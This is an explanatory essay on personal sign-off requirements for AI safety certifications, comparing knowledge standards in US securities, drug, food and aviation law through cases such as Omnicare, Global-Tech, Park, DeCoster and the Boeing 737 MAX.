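# Personal sign-off on AI safety and what the signer must know

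## What a personal safety certification is and what a signer can be held to

A certification is a statement, signed by a named person and relied on by others, that something is true, compliant or safe. Regulators ask for one when they cannot check every detail. A drug company's representative signs the application to sell a new medicine, an engineer seals the drawings of a building, and the chief executive of a listed company signs its accounts. Aviation and nuclear power have their own versions, and since 2024 legislators have included similar signature requirements in laws and bills on artificial intelligence. The signer is the individual named on the document, not the company. If the statement proves false, a prosecutor, court or licensing board has a particular person to pursue.

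A certification has five parts: a signer, a statement, an inquiry duty, a knowledge standard, and a penalty. Duties that look alike often differ in only one of these. The signer may be the person who did the work, an executive far above it, or an outsider such as an auditor. An inquiry duty requires the signer to carry out or obtain specified checks before signing, though some laws omit it and let the signer decide how hard to look. The knowledge standard is the state of mind that an accuser must prove before the signer can be punished for a false certification. Penalties range from a fine or a lost license to prison.

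In AI, the companies concerned are frontier developers. They train frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that take very large computing power to train. Laws usually set the threshold at more than 10^26 operations. Before releasing a model, a developer runs evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do or tends to do. One evaluation might measure how much of a cyberattack the model can complete unaided. The developer then compares the results with its safety framework, its published rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. A head of safety who certifies a release is therefore vouching for the test results, the company's conduct under its own rules, and a conclusion about how dangerous the model is.

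### Facts, compliance and judgments

In an invented case, the head of safety at a frontier developer signs a release statement: "The model attempted all 200 tasks in our cyberattack evaluation and solved 9. We followed our safety framework. The risk from releasing this model is acceptably low." But the testing software ended 90 tasks early and logged each as a failure, so the model attempted only 110 in full. An engineer noticed and sent the head of safety a memo, which she has not opened. When the team repeats the evaluation after release, the model solves 70 tasks.

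Her opening sentence is a statement of fact, and the logs prove it false. Her sentence about the framework is a statement of compliance, so testing it means comparing the conduct with the framework's rules. If the framework requires a complete cyberattack evaluation before every release, the logs prove this sentence false too. If it requires only "adequate" testing, someone must first decide what is adequate, which gives the signer room to argue.

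The sentence about risk is a judgment, the hardest kind of statement to prove false. A low risk is still a risk, so neither a disaster after release nor a year without one shows whether the estimate was right. Measurement also cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. Two competent people who both knew the corrected score of 70 could still disagree about whether to release.

The U.S. Supreme Court explained how securities law treats such statements in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy company, said in a document filed with regulators before a share sale that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued too. The statute the funds relied on did not require them to prove that Omnicare meant to deceive anyone,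 but they still could not win merely by showing that its belief was mistaken. Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a chief executive who announces that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. If a rival had released a sharper set a month earlier, her statement would be untrue, even if she made it in good faith. If she had instead said "I believe" they have the highest resolution, the statement would be true, because it reports only her view and she does hold it.

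A sincere opinion can still mislead. An opinion counts as a false statement of fact if the speaker does not hold it or if it contains a false fact, as "the risk is low because the model solved only 9 tasks" would if the model had solved more. It also misleads if the speaker omits facts about its basis that contradict what a reasonable reader would assume. An investor who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" expects that somebody consulted a lawyer, and a reader of a safety judgment would presumably expect a working evaluation. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that an opinion is not misleading merely because it omits one junior lawyer's doubts about a practice that six senior colleagues approved. Omitting a lone engineer's dissent about how to read the results would be similar, but omitting a warning that the test itself failed is more serious because the judgment depends on the test.

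*Omnicare* interprets a securities statute, so it applies to an AI certification by analogy, although Kagan found the same principles in the general law of misrepresentation. Omnicare's disputed sentences were about its legal compliance, and the words "we believe" made them statements of opinion. A legislature that wants an enforceable compliance statement therefore has reason to prescribe the wording.

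### What the signer knew

Most cases depend on the signer's state of mind as well as on whether the statement was false. American lawyers usually describe states of mind in the terms of the Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute completed in 1962 for states to adopt. According to the law review article *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022), the Code has influenced American criminal law most through its culpability provisions, chiefly section 2.02. That section, as reproduced in UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code*, ranks four states of mind from most to least blameworthy: purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. Purpose matters little here, because a signer can know that a statement is false without wanting it to be. Proof of a more blameworthy state satisfies a law that requires a less blameworthy one. Where a criminal law names no state of mind,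 the default is at least recklessness, so a certification law that named none would not normally reach a merely careless signer in a state that follows the Code.

In each version of the example below, the memo sits unopened and the sentence about the 200 tasks is false.

A signer acts knowingly if she is aware that the statement is false. Suppose the engineer told the head of safety in the corridor that 90 tasks had broken off, and she believed him and signed anyway. She is liable under every standard. Not having read the memo is no defense, because she learned its contents from the engineer.

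A signer is willfully blind if they believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Courts treat this as knowledge. The Supreme Court set out the test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent dispute over a deep fryer. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a fryer that the French company SEB had made for a foreign market, which therefore had no US patent markings, and copied everything but its cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. He found nothing and wrote a clean opinion letter. The Court could see no motive for keeping him uninformed except to create plausible deniability.

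Justice Samuel Alito's test requires that the defendant actually believed the fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A merely careless person does not meet the first requirement. The Court rejected the lower court's standard, "deliberate indifference" to a "known risk", as too loose on both requirements. It cited as a forerunner *Spurr v. United States* (1899), which held that a bank officer who certified a check acted willfully if he purposely kept himself ignorant of whether the customer had money in the bank.

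Suppose two colleagues tell the head of safety that the testing software has been crashing all week. She thinks it very likely that the results are incomplete. She sees the memo's subject line, "Cyber evaluation: tasks cut off", and tells her assistant to hold it until after the release. She is willfully blind, and a law that punishes only knowing falsehood applies to her. The same would be true if, like Pentalpha, she had commissioned an outside review and kept the crashes from the reviewer.

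The case is harder if she gives the assistant no instruction, thinks the results are very likely incomplete, does nothing to find out or to avoid finding out, and signs. In the text that UMKC School of Law reproduces, awareness of a high probability is enough for knowledge unless she actually believes the contrary, and no act of avoidance is necessary. *Global-Tech* does require such an act. Federal appeals courts also word the doctrine differently. In the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. David Pierotti*, which arose from a false statement in a gun purchase, the trial judge instructed jurors that a defendant who merely "failed to make an effort to discover the truth" had not acted knowingly. The appeals court upheld the instruction, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Pierotti* (2015). Yet an Eighth Circuit decision cited in *Global-Tech* found deliberate ignorance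 where a defendant had notice that crime was particularly likely and intentionally failed to investigate. Leaving an email unopened on purpose could therefore be treated as deliberate ignorance or as a mere failure to investigate.

Justice Anthony Kennedy argued in his *Global-Tech* dissent that willful blindness is not knowledge. A person can think something highly probable and still conclude that it is not so, and he thought legislators should decide whether to widen a prohibition to cover such people. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Deliberate Ignorance*, addresses part of this objection by barring jurors from finding knowledge if the defendant actually believed the opposite or was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish". A legislature can avoid the dispute by naming willful blindness in the statute.

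A signer is reckless if she was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the statement was false but signed it anyway. Under the Code, disregarding the risk must also be a gross deviation from the conduct of a law-abiding person. In this version, the head of safety knows that her team rewrote the testing software a week ago and that nobody has checked its output. She thinks the results are probably fine. She sees a memo from the evaluation team and means to read it, but signs at the deadline without doing so. A jury could well find her reckless, but it could not find that she acted knowingly, because she neither believed the results were probably wrong nor did anything to avoid finding out.

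A negligent signer was unaware of a risk that a reasonably careful person in that position would have found. Here the head of safety has heard of no trouble, but she let hundreds of messages pile up during release week and never asked the evaluation team whether anything had gone wrong. She sincerely believes what she signed, so she can be held liable only under a negligence standard or a stricter one. Criminal negligence under the Code again requires a gross deviation, this time from reasonable care. Ordinary civil negligence does not, so the same lapse might cost her money without being a crime.

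Strict liability is liability without proof of knowledge or carelessness. Suppose the signer asked every team for objections and received none, and the memo arrived a minute before she signed. She knew exactly as much as the negligent signer did, and although a careful person would not have found the memo in time, she is still liable. Criminal law uses such rules sparingly. The New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability*, which follows the Code, allows conviction without a culpable state of mind only for violations, which rank below misdemeanors. Civil law uses them more often, as the statute in *Omnicare* illustrates. Some laws include a good-faith exception, which excuses a false statement made honestly and on reasonable grounds. This exception makes a strict rule similar to a negligence rule.

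| What the head of safety knew | Law requires knowing falsehood | Law requires recklessness | Law requires negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer told her, and she believed him | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| She thought it highly probable and had the memo held back | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| She knew that nobody had checked the new software | Not liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |
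| Nothing, but a careful person would have asked | Not liable | Not liable | Liable | Liable |
| Nothing, after careful inquiry | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |

Not having read a memo may become a weaker excuse as companies use AI to search their own files. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) proposes to measure what a company knows by how quickly and reliably it could establish a fact. The score for a search is 1/(1 + t/τ) multiplied by one minus the error rate, where t is the search's expected time and τ is a reference time that depends on the context. At a 10 percent error rate, a search that takes the full reference time scores 0.45, and one that takes a hundredth of it scores about 0.89. Above some threshold, the law would treat the company as knowing the fact. Perrier also suggests that a decision not to run an easy query could be evidence of willful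 blindness. For an individual signer, that holds only if she already suspected something, because the speed of a search is no evidence of what she believed. If she suspected nothing, her failure to run the search points to negligence.

### False-statement law and the burden of proof

A false certification can be a federal crime even if the law that requires it contains no penalty. Under *18 U.S. Code § 1001*, anyone who "knowingly and willfully" makes a materially false statement in a matter within the jurisdiction of the federal government faces up to five years in prison. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Tax Manual*, the statement does not have to be made under oath or required by another law. It is material if it could have influenced the agency's decision, even if no official read it. The recipient does not have to be the government either. One prosecution concerned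 falsified test reports that went to a private firm building a federally regulated nuclear plant. But the matter must be federal, so a certificate that only a state agency requires and receives may fall outside the statute.

Silence is harder to prosecute because a charge of concealment requires the government to prove that the defendant had a legal duty to disclose the fact. If the head of safety read the memo, corrected the task count and left out the engineer's other concerns, that charge would fail unless a rule required her to report them.

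Section 1001 also sets a high knowledge standard. The U.S. Department of Justice takes the position that "willfully" requires proof that the defendant knew, at least in a general sense, that the conduct was unlawful. Some appeals courts require only that the defendant made the statement deliberately and knew it was false. Several courts have accepted willful blindness as knowledge. The department's archived guidance page, *Knowingly and Willfully*, advised that reckless disregard of the truth could also count, citing appeals decisions from the 1970s. That advice is hard to reconcile with *Global-Tech*, in which the Court required more than recklessness for willful blindness.

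In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove every element beyond a reasonable doubt, including the signer's state of mind, which jurors usually have to infer from messages, meetings and instructions to staff. In a civil case, a regulator seeking a penalty or an injured person seeking damages generally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. Licensing boards, which can suspend or revoke the right to practice, often apply that lower burden too, though some states require "clear and convincing" evidence, an intermediate standard. The burden of proof is separate from the knowledge standard, and either can decide a case. If the evidence makes it 70 percent likely that the head of safety had the memo held back, a civil claim for knowing falsehood can succeed where a prosecution over the same statement should fail. Unlike engineers and accountants, heads of AI safety generally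 have no license that a board could suspend or revoke.

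## Drug approval, from the signed application to officers liable without knowledge

US drug law requires signatures at several points before a drug reaches the market, and most of them expose signers to prosecution only for statements they knew were false. Under another rule in the same body of law, an executive can go to prison without having signed anything and without proof that they knew of the violation. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug, has worked with both approaches for decades.

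### The investigator's promises

A company that wants to test a drug on people (the sponsor) recruits an investigator, usually a doctor, to run the trial at each site. The sponsor must obtain a signed Form FDA 1572 from the investigator before the investigator begins. According to FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2010), the investigator affirms by signing that they are qualified and commits to following the agency's regulations. The investigator promises, among other things, to conduct or supervise the study personally, follow its written plan (the protocol), report harmful effects and keep accurate records.

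The form requires little inquiry from the signer. FDA recommends that investigators read and understand the protocol and the sponsor's summary of existing evidence about the drug before signing. The regulations set no minimum qualifications, so the sponsor judges who is expert enough. The sponsor keeps the form unless it chooses to send it on.

A willfully false statement on the form is a crime under section 1001, the federal false-statement law. But most of the form is promises, and a broken promise does not prove that the signer lied when making it. An investigator who signs in good faith and then neglects the trial has probably not committed that crime. FDA can instead disqualify investigators who "repeatedly or deliberately" break the rules or submit false information, which ends their work on drug trials. Because repeated violations are enough, FDA can act against recurring carelessness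 without proving intent.

When prosecutors do pursue investigators, they usually charge them over events in the clinical trial. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Enforcement Review* (2026), a law firm's annual survey, describes an investigator in Florida who falsely claimed to have been present at every patient visit in two asthma trials. He pleaded guilty to making false statements to FDA, and in June 2025 a judge sentenced him to three years of supervised release and a $10,000 fine. Knowledge is easy to prove in such a case because a person knows where he was. In June 2026 prosecutors accused a principal investigator and staff at another Florida research center of inventing test results for people who never took part. The Justice Department's *Doctor and Staff Charged with Falsifying Data in Clinical Drug Trials* lists charges of wire fraud and conspiracy, which each carry a maximum sentence of 20 years,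 compared with five years under section 1001.

### The company's certification of its data

After the trials, the company submits its results with Form FDA 356h. A responsible official or an agent acting for the company signs the form. The signer promises to send FDA new safety information and to obey the rules on manufacturing and labeling. The signer also certifies that the data have been reviewed and are true and accurate "to the best of my knowledge".

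An application can run to hundreds of thousands of pages, so the official has to rely on statisticians, chemists and doctors for nearly all of it. The form does not specify who must review the data or how. Its qualifying phrase turns a claim about the data into a claim about what the signer knows, much as "we believe" did in *Omnicare*. If a laboratory faked a result without the official's knowledge, the certification is still true. But the form also states as plain fact that the data were reviewed, and that statement is false if no review took place.

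Section 1001 again supplies the criminal penalty, so the signer faces prison only if a prosecutor proves a knowing falsehood. FDA can withdraw the drug's approval if the application contained an untrue statement of material fact, even if the signer made an honest error.

Makers of certain medical devices sign a broader statement. In FDA's *Premarket Notification Truthful And Accurate Statement*, the signer certifies a belief that the data are accurate and "that no material fact has been omitted". The signer must be a responsible person at the firm, not an outside consultant. A clause about omissions would matter to a head of safety who corrected the task count but left out the engineer's other concerns. If she had certified that she omitted nothing material, prosecutors could charge her with making a false statement without having to prove concealment.

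### The certification about debarred people

Every drug application must also include a certification about who worked on it. In the late 1980s, investigators found that generic drug companies had bribed FDA reviewers and submitted false data. Congress responded in 1992 by giving FDA the power to debar offenders, or ban them from working for companies that seek drug approvals. An individual convicted of a federal felony connected with drug approval faces a permanent ban. For some lesser offenses, the ban depends on a finding that the conduct "undermines the process for the regulation of drugs", according to the statute published by GovInfo.

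Under 21 U.S.C. 335a(k), the applicant certifies that it did not and will not use the services of a debarred person "in any capacity" in connection with the application. Under FDA's checklist for new applications, staff are not to accept "to the best of my knowledge" in this certification. Requiring a firm statement is reasonable because a company can easily check its own employees against the names of debarred people that FDA publishes. Contractors' staff are harder to check, so companies commonly ask their contractors for the same certification.

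An honest mistake is still not a crime under section 1001. A separate civil penalty applies to an applicant that "knowingly" used a debarred person. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main federal law on these products, defines "knowingly" to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. A company that had good reason to suspect a consultant but never checked the debarment list could be liable. Statutes differ on whether "knowingly" covers recklessness, so the knowledge standard in a certification law may depend on how that law defines the word.

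### The Qualified Person in the European Union

European Union law gives one individual a larger role at a later stage, the release of each batch. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, a licensed drug manufacturer must always have at least one Qualified Person available, who personally certifies every batch before its release. By then, regulators have already decided that the medicine's benefits outweigh its risks. The Qualified Person certifies that the manufacturer made and checked the batch according to the law, the terms of the approval and good manufacturing practice, the EU's rules for drug factories. In the terms used for the head of safety's release statement, this is a statement of compliance. Laboratory tests and production records can confirm or refute most of it.

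The directive normally requires a Qualified Person to have completed a university course of at least four years in pharmacy, medicine, veterinary medicine, chemistry, pharmaceutical technology or biology. They also need two years of practical experience at a licensed manufacturer, including laboratory testing of medicines. A longer degree reduces the experience required. Neither US form has equivalent requirements. The sponsor decides who is qualified to sign Form 1572, and the signer of Form 356h needs authority from the company but no scientific training.

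A Qualified Person cannot watch every step, especially when different factories make the active ingredient, press the tablets and pack them. Annex 16 of the EU's manufacturing guide sets out how far the Qualified Person may rely on other people. They must personally ensure that the manufacturer's license permits the certification and that a register records it. Trained staff or outside firms can handle many other tasks, such as auditing suppliers, reviewing test results and investigating departures from the approved process. A Qualified Person at another site can confirm an earlier stage in writing. But the person who certifies the batch must have detailed knowledge of the steps they take responsibility for and continuing assurance that their reliance on the company's quality system is well founded.

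In the version where the head of safety knew that nobody had checked the rewritten testing software, a similar rule would have barred her from relying on her team's results without some evidence that the software worked.

The register must remain available to inspectors for at least five years. Member states have to enforce Qualified Persons' duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct, and they may suspend a Qualified Person as soon as proceedings begin. The directive sets no standard for what a Qualified Person must have known to be punished, so this depends on national law. Under Germany's Medicinal Products Act, for example, intentionally putting an unsafe medicine on the market carries up to three years in prison, and doing so negligently carries up to one year. A Qualified Person who released an unsafe batch could face either charge.

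### Officers who signed nothing

Under the responsible corporate officer rule, executives who had the power to prevent a violation of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act can be guilty of a misdemeanor, even if they signed nothing. The Act prohibits companies from selling adulterated products, such as contaminated food, and misbranded ones, such as drugs with false labels. The misdemeanor covers first violations and carries a maximum of one year in prison. *Executive Order on Overcriminalization* (2025), an article on the legal blog Subject to Inquiry, explains that prosecutors do not have to prove intent, which makes this a form of strict liability. A violation with intent to defraud or mislead consumers or the FDA is a felony.

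The rule dates from *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich ran Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers and repackaged them under its own label. The company shipped misbranded and adulterated drugs. The jury could not agree on whether the company was guilty but convicted Dotterweich, although no evidence showed that he had taken part in the shipments. An appeals court threw out the conviction because it held that the law was aimed at the business. The Supreme Court restored it by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that Congress had placed the risk on people standing "in responsible relation to a public danger", even if they were otherwise innocent. He reasoned that consumers could not protect themselves at all. The Court declined to define which employees had such a relation and left that to juries and the good sense of prosecutors.

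*United States v. Park* (1975) tested the rule on a much larger company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, which Chief Justice Warren Burger described as a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 stores and 16 warehouses. In 1970 FDA wrote to Park about unsanitary conditions at a warehouse in Philadelphia. In late 1971 its inspectors found rodents in the Baltimore warehouse, and the agency wrote to him again. When inspectors returned in March 1972, conditions had improved, but rodents were still contaminating food.

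Acme pleaded guilty and Park went to trial. He testified that after the second letter he had consulted the company's vice president for legal affairs, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was taking corrective action. Park said he did not see what more he could usefully have done. He conceded that the problems in Philadelphia and Baltimore suggested his system for handling sanitation was not working perfectly. The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 on each.

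The Supreme Court upheld the conviction six to three. Burger held that officers have a duty to seek out and remedy violations and, above all, to set up measures to prevent them. He called these requirements "demanding, and perhaps onerous", but reasoned that people voluntarily take positions of authority over public health. Delegating work did not relieve Park of the duty. Courts have since required officers to anticipate and make up for the failings of the people they delegate to.

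Burger allowed one defense, that the officer was powerless to prevent the violation, because the law does not require what is "objectively impossible". The officer must first produce some evidence of this, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond a reasonable doubt. Justice Potter Stewart, in dissent, accepted that officers owe the public a high duty of care. But he thought a jury had to find at least negligence, and that the trial judge's instructions had let jurors convict Park because of his position.

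Under a comparable rule for AI, the chief executive in the release example could be liable for an unsafe release even if only the head of safety signed the statement.

### DeCoster and the question of prison

Park's fine was trivial, so his case left open whether a court could imprison an officer on the same basis. The Eighth Circuit addressed that question in 2016 in *United States v. DeCoster*. Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. According to the National Law Review's *Father and Son Food Company Executives Sentenced to Prison for Salmonella Outbreak*, they ran six farms with five million hens, and the company's eggs caused a 2010 salmonella outbreak that affected as many as 56,000 people. Tests of the farms had found salmonella increasingly often since 2006. Midpage's case summary, *United States v. Austin DeCoster*, adds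 that FDA investigators found rodent infestations and that employees had falsified records and bribed a federal inspector.

Both men pleaded guilty to the misdemeanor as responsible officers. In the plea agreements, they accepted that they had the authority to detect and prevent the problem, and the government accepted that they had not known the eggs were contaminated. The judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. They appealed, arguing that it was unconstitutional to imprison people for an offense that required no guilty knowledge.

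They lost by two votes to one, although two of the three judges would have required some fault before prison. In her lead opinion in *United States v. Austin DeCoster*, Murphy (2016) distinguished the officer rule from vicarious liability, which means punishing one person for what another did. The DeCosters were liable for their own failure to prevent or remedy the violations, and neither claimed to have been powerless (Food Safety News, *8th Circuit approves jail sentences for egg men in 2-1 ruling*, 2016). She concluded that a short sentence for an offense of this kind did not violate due process even without proof of a guilty mind. Judge Raymond Gruender agreed with the result, but he read *Park* as requiring negligence and thought the trial judge had found the DeCosters negligent. Judge Arlen Beam dissented because he found no precedent for imprisoning officers without some proof of a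 guilty mind, and he saw no such proof in this case. In May 2017 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

The DeCosters' state of mind still mattered at sentencing. They had agreed that the judge could find the relevant facts on the civil burden of proof, and the judge used that standard to decide how much they should have known about conditions on the farms. After a conviction under a strict rule, a judge can therefore consider the signer's or officer's fault without the proof that a criminal trial would require.

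### How often prosecutors use the rule, and with what effect

Law firms have described the frequency of these prosecutions differently. Hogan Lovells' *Re-emergence of FDA Park Doctrine Prosecutions* reported that FDA had renewed its interest in the rule after years of dormancy. After *DeCoster*, Liskow's *U.S. Supreme Court's Decision Not to Take Certiorari* called its use "relatively rare". But Hogan Lovells' *White House Issues Executive Order Limiting Criminal Enforcement of Regulatory Offenses*, written in 2025, described regular use over the previous decade, including after fatal outbreaks of foodborne illness. These descriptions are compatible if prosecutors bring a few cases in most years, but none is based on a published count. The cases are difficult to count because an officer can plead guilty to the misdemeanor without anyone establishing what the officer knew.

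The best-known cases followed serious harm. Insurance Journal's *Healthcare Execs Facing 'Responsible Corporate Officer' Strict Liability* (2011) recounts how executives pleaded guilty in 2007 over the misbranding of the painkiller OxyContin. In November 2011, a judge sentenced three former executives of the device maker Synthes to between five and nine months in prison over an illegal test of a bone cement. Three patients treated with the product had died during surgery. The executives did not admit that they knowingly broke the law, and prosecutors did not have to prove it.

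FDA's criteria help explain this pattern. FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2021) states that an officer can be liable without intent, negligence, knowledge or participation. It directs staff to consider whether the violation harmed the public, was obvious or widespread, or followed earlier warnings. Staff may also consider the officer's knowledge and participation. An officer who had no warning of a minor problem could therefore be convicted, but is unlikely to be prosecuted.

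There is little evidence that the rule changes conduct. FDA's manual says these prosecutions "can have a strong deterrent effect" on defendants and other companies, but it cites no data. Acme's Baltimore warehouse improved between inspections, but that followed a warning letter and came before any prosecution. Quality Egg's problems grew from 2006 to 2010, more than 30 years after *Park*, so the threat of prosecution did not prevent them. Neither case shows how many other companies kept their farms and warehouses clean because of the rule. A convincing test would compare similar companies before and after a change in the risk of prosecution, which would be hard with only a handful of cases, most of them brought after a disaster.

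### Is it fair to punish an officer who did not know?

A criminal conviction carries blame as well as a penalty, and critics object to blaming someone without proof that they did anything wrong. An article published by the Federalist Society (2012), a conservative and libertarian legal organization, describes the rule as convicting officers for wrongdoing "on their watch" without any showing of personal fault. Justice Frank Murphy made the same objection in his *Dotterweich* dissent, arguing that guilt is personal. The consequences can also be much heavier than Park's $250 fine. After the OxyContin pleas, the government excluded the executives from federal health programs for 12 years, which effectively shut them out of the industry. An appeals court accepted in 2012 that their misdemeanors could justify exclusion, but found that officials had not adequately explained its length. According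 to FDA's manual, a second violation is a felony even without intent to defraud.

Defenders reply that officers can prevent violations they do not know about. Without seeing any rodents himself, Park could hire a better sanitation manager, order more inspections or check whether the Philadelphia problem existed elsewhere. Executives also influence what they learn through their choice of which reports to receive and their treatment of staff who bring bad news. If liability required knowledge, executives could protect themselves by arranging to hear little. Under the officer rule, this offers much less protection because ignorance of the violation is no defense. It may still help, since an officer who learns of a violation and conceals it risks a felony charge.

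The reply is strong when an officer neglected an obvious precaution, but weaker when the officer took every reasonable precaution and still failed. The only defense in *Park* is impossibility, and many possible measures are not reasonable. Acme, for example, could have inspected every warehouse every day. If a careful officer does not do this and rodents get in, the officer is not guilty under a negligence standard but is guilty under the rule in FDA's manual. Gruender's reading of *Park* would remove this difference. Courts have had few occasions to decide which reading is right, because prosecutors choose cases with warnings and serious harm.

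Defendants who knew more have also not always received heavier sentences. Ropes & Gray describes the case of Magellan Diagnostics, whose lead tests gave inaccurately low results. In March 2025 its former chief executive pleaded guilty to a felony that included intent to defraud and mislead, and later received a year of home detention and a $10,000 fine. The company's former head of quality and regulatory affairs admitted making false statements to FDA and received a year of probation and a $600 fine. The DeCosters, whom the government did not accuse of knowing that their eggs were contaminated, went to prison and paid $100,000 each. The scale of the harm may explain part of this difference, but the difference still makes the fairness objection harder to dismiss.

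### The 2025 executive order and what followed

President Donald Trump made a version of the objection in his executive order of May 9, 2025, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*. The order calls strict liability offenses "generally disfavored" and directs agencies to consider civil or administrative enforcement instead. It says prosecutors should focus on people who allegedly knew their conduct was unlawful. It also gave agencies a year to list their criminal regulatory offenses and the state of mind each one requires.

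The order fits the officer rule imperfectly. Its stated aim is to protect people from punishment under regulations "they have no reason to know exist[s]". Park and the DeCosters knew that the law prohibited selling contaminated food. They said they lacked knowledge of the facts, or the ability to do more about them. Before referring a case to prosecutors, agencies must weigh, among other factors, whether the person had specialized knowledge or held a license in the industry, which would count against many drug executives. The order also defines a criminal regulatory offense as a regulation with a criminal penalty, whereas the prohibition Park violated is in a statute. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and this one gives defendants no rights they could enforce in court. *Dotterweich* and *Park* therefore remain good law, and the order mainly affects which cases the government chooses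 to bring.

FDA's parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), announced its policy on criminal referrals in June 2025 (Reed Smith, *HHS Announces Policy on Criminal Referrals for Regulatory Violations*). It followed in May 2026 with an inventory of 26 criminal regulatory offenses, 14 of them at FDA (HHS, 2026). Seven of the FDA offenses carry strict liability, and the other seven require either intent to defraud or mislead or a previous conviction. HHS wrote that enforcement should prioritize intentional, knowing or willful misconduct. It promised to evaluate alternatives to strict liability "where appropriate" but did not commit to abandoning it.

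Ropes & Gray thinks the order, if agencies follow it as written, could significantly reduce criminal cases under the Act. Misdemeanor charges would become less attractive to prosecutors, and felony convictions can bring mandatory exclusion from government health programs. Three lawyers whose article McGuireWoods summarized argued instead that prosecutors might bring felony charges more often, including in cases they would previously have settled with a misdemeanor plea. Under both predictions, prosecutors would make less use of the misdemeanor charge, which requires no knowledge.

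Prosecutions of individuals have continued, and several since the order have been based on intent. In June 2025 a jury convicted a former vice president of a drug compounding company of conspiring to distribute adulterated and misbranded animal drugs with intent to defraud and mislead. In December 2025 a doctor who ran a sleep clinic in Washington State pleaded guilty to a similar felony. According to Ropes & Gray, he bought at least 500 used and recalled breathing machines, and his staff removed the allegedly toxic foam with screwdrivers and hooks before giving the machines to patients. In November 2026, *Florida doctor, staff members convicted of falsifying clinical trials* (Weaver, 2026) reported convictions over invented trial data.

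A guilty plea in October 2026 came closer to the officer rule. According to the Justice Department's *ScriptSourcing and CEO Plead Guilty, Others Indicted* (2026), the owner of a company that sourced cheap prescription drugs abroad admitted causing misbranded drugs to enter interstate commerce. But he ran the company himself, and it openly sold its foreign-sourcing program to employers. His case therefore doesn't show whether prosecutors would still charge an executive who did not know what subordinates were doing.

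Even a clear fall in such cases would be hard to attribute to the order. In 2025 the Justice Department also dissolved its Consumer Protection Branch, which had coordinated enforcement of the Act, and moved its work to other units. Both the department and FDA lost many experienced lawyers and investigators that year.

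## Delegated aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

In the United States, a Boeing engineer can sign a finding that a Boeing design meets federal safety standards, and the finding counts as the government's own. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design before airlines can fly it, and has delegated part of that work to industry for more than 50 years. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Investigators then traced who had approved the aircraft's flight-control software and what each of them knew.

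### Who signs, and on whose behalf

Congress allows the FAA to delegate examinations, tests and inspections to "a qualified private person". The FAA can appoint an individual engineer as a designated engineering representative, who may work for a manufacturer or as an independent consultant. The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) created the system that large manufacturers now use. Under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA authorizes a company to do the work through a unit of its own employees. *14 CFR Part 183* describes both individual and corporate delegates as representatives of the Administrator, the head of the FAA.

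An individual designee signs Form 8110-3, and a member of an ODA unit signs Form 8100-9. Both forms are statements of compliance. The signer lists particular documents, such as a stress analysis or a flight-test report, along with particular regulations, and states only that those documents satisfy those regulations.

The company makes a broader statement. *Compliance with applicable requirements*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires an applicant for design approval to show that it has met every applicable requirement and to certify that it has done so. The FAA has issued nonbinding guidance on this statement, *Applicant's Showing of Compliance and Certifying Statement of Compliance* (2011). The rule itself does not specify which officer must sign or what that officer must check or know. It also requires certification only of compliance, so nobody has to certify that the aircraft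 is safe.

The manufacturer must show that its aircraft complies with regulations, and the FAA must determine whether it does. When the FAA delegates that finding, the manufacturer's employees do both jobs. The unit member owes a duty to the FAA but depends on the manufacturer for a salary, a supervisor and a career.

A signer who knowingly lies on one of these forms can be prosecuted under section 1001, the federal false-statement law. FAA rules also prohibit fraudulent, intentionally false or misleading statements in an application. As a lesser penalty, FAA can remove a designee who "has not properly performed" the duties, whatever the designee knew. But removals are rare and slow. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote, FAA took more than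 three years to remove one individual designee after becoming concerned about his work.

### The case for delegation, and its weak point

FAA delegates certification work to manufacturers' engineers because they know their products better than any regulator can, and because it has too few specialists to check everything itself. Most aviation authorities delegate for the same reasons. From 2010 to 2018, when FAA delegated heavily, US airlines operated about ten million flights a year and had one passenger fatality in the whole period. After the crashes, FAA convened an international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), concluded that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged.

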